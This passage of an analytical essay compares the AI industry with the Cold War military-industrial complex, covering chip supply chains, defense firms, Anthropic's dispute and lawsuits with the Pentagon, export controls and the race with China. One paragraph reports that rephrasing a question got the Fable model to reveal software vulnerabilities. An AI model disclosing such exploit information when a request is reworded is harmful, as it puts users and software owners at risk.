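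Several of the most important companies in the AI chip supply chain are also foreign. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's most advanced processors. It relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. In Eisenhower's time, the US government could pay for a contractor's factory, audit the contractor's books and decide whether the company survived. It has much less control over these foreign suppliers, and building domestic replacements would take many years.

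### Companies that do resemble prime contractors

By contrast, most defense technology firms, which build specifically for the military, need government contracts to repay their investors, even though such firms together receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars, according to Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey discloses that he works for one of these firms, Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands.

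He complains that the military pays for such software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran has drained them. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money but set none aside for AI software, so he wants Congress to add a line for it. He may well be right about the military's needs, but a supplier with one customer is asking Congress to protect the budget that pays for its product, as the aircraft makers did in 1947.

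Anduril has much the same problem on a larger scale. It develops its weapons with investors' money and then offers them for sale, instead of relying on cost-plus contracts. This gives it a stronger reason to control costs than the old contractors had. It also means its investors need very large military orders, since civilians cannot buy the product.

The drone budget shows how uncertain those orders are. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion in 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that had $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of the increase depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee put an additional $3 billion for the office into its regular bill. A drone maker that planned for the full request would have a strong reason to lobby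 if Congress approved far less.

Palantir is less dependent on government sales than Anduril but closer to a prime contractor than any frontier lab is. Government customers provided about 55 percent of its revenue in 2024. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request lists Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets, by name in a $2.3 billion item that also covers another targeting network. However, Palantir also sells to hospitals, banks and manufacturers, and with this growing civilian business it could withstand losing a government program.

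SpaceX owns xAI, so it is both a frontier lab and a large military supplier. In 2025 the Space Force assigned it 28 of 54 national security launches planned over several years, for about $5.9 billion. The military would struggle to reach orbit without it. But most of SpaceX's 2025 revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet service, and investors valued the company at $1.77 trillion when it went public in June 2026. SpaceX is as important to the military as a prime contractor but doesn't depend on it financially, which probably puts it in a stronger position than Lockheed or Boeing ever had.

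### Whether private money will need public support

Private investors may be paying only for now, and the companies may turn to the government when the money runs short. Their finances show signs of strain. The four big companies had $62.4 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

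For now, shareholders are the people these companies have to satisfy. Chittum reports that when Alphabet's results disappointed them in October, its shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, losing $500 billion in value. That was more than the Pentagon's entire budget for weapons and research that year, so no defense official could threaten Alphabet with a comparable loss by cancelling an order.

The government has put public money into the industry, mostly into chips and electricity. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, largely by converting grants it had already promised. It awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants for factories in Arizona. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. These total $16.5 billion, about 2 percent of what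 the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Tax breaks are harder to add up and may be worth more. The 2025 tax law lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year, which is very valuable to companies filling data centers with servers, though other industries can use it too.

Government support could become much larger. In its 2027 request, the Pentagon asked for $20.2 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which uses federal credit to draw private investors into national security projects, and $1 billion for a new fund to invest in important technologies and supply chains. Neither is only for AI, but the $46 billion arsenal is. The government would own the arsenal's supercomputers, keep them in secure data centers, and use commercial capacity when demand is high. Owning the equipment would give the government an alternative to cloud providers, much as its arsenals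 once gave it an alternative to private arms makers. It would also make the government a major customer for chips.

OpenAI has at least considered asking for a federal guarantee. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance its computing. She soon withdrew the word, Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. But OpenAI had also asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, so it was not opposed to all public help.

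The aircraft makers asked Washington for help when their civilian orders dried up, a problem the AI companies do not yet have. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. But if demand fell well short of commitments like Alphabet's, the companies could make the argument the Finletter Commission accepted in 1948, that the country must not lose the capacity. They would have far larger debts than the aircraft makers had.

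## State control, dual-use technology and rivalry with China

In the United States, only the government can lawfully buy a bomber, whereas most of the economy can use a frontier AI model, which makes the model a general-purpose technology. It is also dual-use, because it has both civilian and military uses, such as drafting a shop's emails and summarizing an army's intelligence reports. An AI company that dislikes the military's terms can therefore reject them and keep most of its customers. The military can also go elsewhere, because several companies sell fairly similar models. In 2026, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

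### Anthropic's refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

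Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law gave little protection. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that the military, not a vendor, should decide how it uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei in February that his concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a vendor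 during an operation. Michael's other complaint, that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, is weaker, since Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in the field, whatever its motives.

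Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February and made two contradictory threats. He might designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from certain government systems and contracts on security grounds. Or he might declare Claude essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply it. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

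Axios reports that hours later OpenAI signed the deal Anthropic had turned down. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He apologized for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). One lab's refusal could not stop the Pentagon from using AI as it wanted unless the other labs refused too.

### What the refusal cost

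Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Amodei wrote two days later that it left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only work done directly for the Pentagon. In court, Anthropic said that the full set of restrictions could cost it "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 revenue and at least half of its sales to defense contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Neither statement is neutral, since the company had reason to reassure customers and to impress a judge. Its fast revenue growth in the first half of the year supports Amodei's statement, though a court had blocked the restrictions from late March, which may have limited the losses.

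Hegseth's first announcement would have been much harder for Anthropic to survive. Axios pointed out that, taken literally, it would have cut Anthropic off from Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia also does business with the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude through their marketplaces, are Pentagon contractors too. The Pentagon was a minor customer of Anthropic, but it could threaten to ruin the company because it was also a customer of the businesses Anthropic relied on. The Air Force, by contrast, could hurt Curtiss-Wright without telling its suppliers to stay away.

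Selling to the whole economy protects a lab from the loss of military orders but exposes it to this kind of boycott. The protection therefore depends on whether the law allows the boycott.

### The two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under that statute and the Constitution. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to impose the boycott.

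Lin did not believe that officials thought Anthropic was a saboteur. The two limits were already in Anthropic's terms when the Pentagon, after 18 months of vetting, granted it a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here". The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. But Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, so her ruling doesn't give AI companies a right to sell to the military on their own terms.

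The second statute, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. It rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support for AI regulation.

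At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every frontier model, and Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. The majority's better argument is that a military can't plan around terms its supplier might dispute during a campaign. This is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't obviously make Anthropic a security threat. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

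In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's statements show that lawmakers had other threats in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

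Meanwhile the Pentagon found it could replace much of what Claude did. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). It also promised to "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which suggests it had previously relied on one. The view that the government depends on its suppliers was more accurate in February than in June. But Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. The Pentagon seems able to replace any particular lab for routine work, but it may still need whichever lab has the best model.

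### Powers beyond purchasing

The government disrupted Anthropic's business far more in June than in February, when it had tried to take away some of the company's customers. It did this through export controls, which it can impose without being a customer. These controls require a government license before listed technology may go to foreign users, including foreigners inside the United States. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. They stayed offline until 1 July.

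The reported trigger was a test by Amazon, which has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and also sells rival models. According to press accounts that Roytburg summarizes, Amazon's researchers found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities, and they took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competitors' models could do the same. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model that writes secure code. If the accounts are right, officials acted on technical advice from a company that competes with the one they restricted. Eisenhower worried that experts could capture public policy, and that problem is worse if the experts are also rivals of the company concerned.

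Ten days before the Commerce order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a "voluntary" system for giving the government early access to powerful models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the order directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a procedure for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is covered. The government can then get access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, a decision made under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

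*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that this is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion in June. One reason to agree is that the government restricted two leading labs' newest models within a month of the order, and any lab planning a release will know this. However, no law requires a lab to ask permission, and the government restricted Fable with export controls, which existed before the order.

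"Licensing" is too favorable a term in one respect, because a normal license has published criteria that an applicant can show it meets. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

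This discretion gives the companies a new reason to seek influence. The contractors of 1961 cultivated officials because officials placed the orders. An AI lab with plenty of civilian customers can do without government orders, but it still needs officials' goodwill if they can delay its next model without stating a rule. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes broad executive discretion as the administration's preferred way of governing in general. If so, many other industries face the same discretion, and the labs' position has less to do with AI than with this presidency.

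### The missile gap and the race with China

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence supports. The standard example is the missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and the Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights that he could not publish. In his last State of the Union message, five days before the farewell address, he said the gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Kennedy administration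 went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

This did not require anyone to lie, because the evidence was thin and secret, underestimating seemed more dangerous than overestimating, and the people making the highest estimates stood to gain from them.

Claims about the "race with China" are easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles were in 1960, when hardly anyone outside the government could count them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so researchers can test them directly. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the strongest American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Chinese labs are close behind, though public tests may flatter them, and American labs keep some of their best models private.

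People are more likely to exaggerate what follows from the lead. Nobody can tell from a seven-month lag whether losing the lead would be a disaster or a commercial nuisance, or how much a safety rule would shorten it. Yet people use the race to settle such questions. According to Loesel's *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026), when Trump rescinded the Biden order that made labs share safety test results with the government, he treated the requirement as a threat to America's lead over China. Stratfor similarly warned that the restrictions of June 2026 could hand Chinese rivals a victory. That could well be true of sales abroad, since a customer who loses access to Fable can download a Chinese model, but nobody has measured the effect.

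The missile gap helped the Air Force get missiles. The AI companies pay for most of their own expansion, so they mainly use the race with China to ask for light regulation. They haven't always got it, because the administration that cited competition when it repealed Biden's testing rule also took Fable offline on security grounds.

### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Cold War arms makers could not sell to the Soviet Union. They all got more orders when the Soviet threat grew, so they shared an interest in a gloomy view of Soviet intentions. Nvidia, by contrast, has a large potential market in China. The country provided 13 percent of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and the company benefits if Washington regards China as a customer.

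In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump against the restriction, and the administration reversed it in July. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. This gave the government a financial stake in sales that its controls were supposed to limit.

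Huang argues that American controls push Chinese customers toward Huawei, which makes competing chips, and that the United States wins if the world builds on American technology. Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China, and in January 2026 he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Both positions suit the men's companies, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them. Amazon and Microsoft, which need chips themselves, backed a bill in 2025 that would have made Nvidia serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

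A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went against Nvidia's interests. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips located in other countries. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

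If Moonshot is right, Chinese models are close behind partly because they run on American-designed chips. In that case, American chip designers have been helping to create the competition that American labs cite when they ask for help. Lockheed, by contrast, never sold the Soviet Union parts for its missiles. Chip designers and labs are therefore much less likely to form a single lobby around the foreign threat than arms makers were in 1961, though Nvidia and the labs can still agree on other things, such as cheap electricity.

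On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could keep using it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The Chinese draft restricts foreigners' access less than the American order that took Fable offline did.

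The Chinese state has much more control over its companies than the US government does. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, and a 2017 law obliges organizations to assist intelligence work. In practice, the system is less unified than its name suggests. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a Georgetown University study of Chinese military AI contracts, found many newer private firms and universities among the suppliers, alongside state-owned arms makers. The Chinese military, like the Pentagon, has to look for AI outside its traditional contractors. But a Chinese lab that objected to the military's terms probably could not sue the defense ministry and win, as Anthropic did in California.
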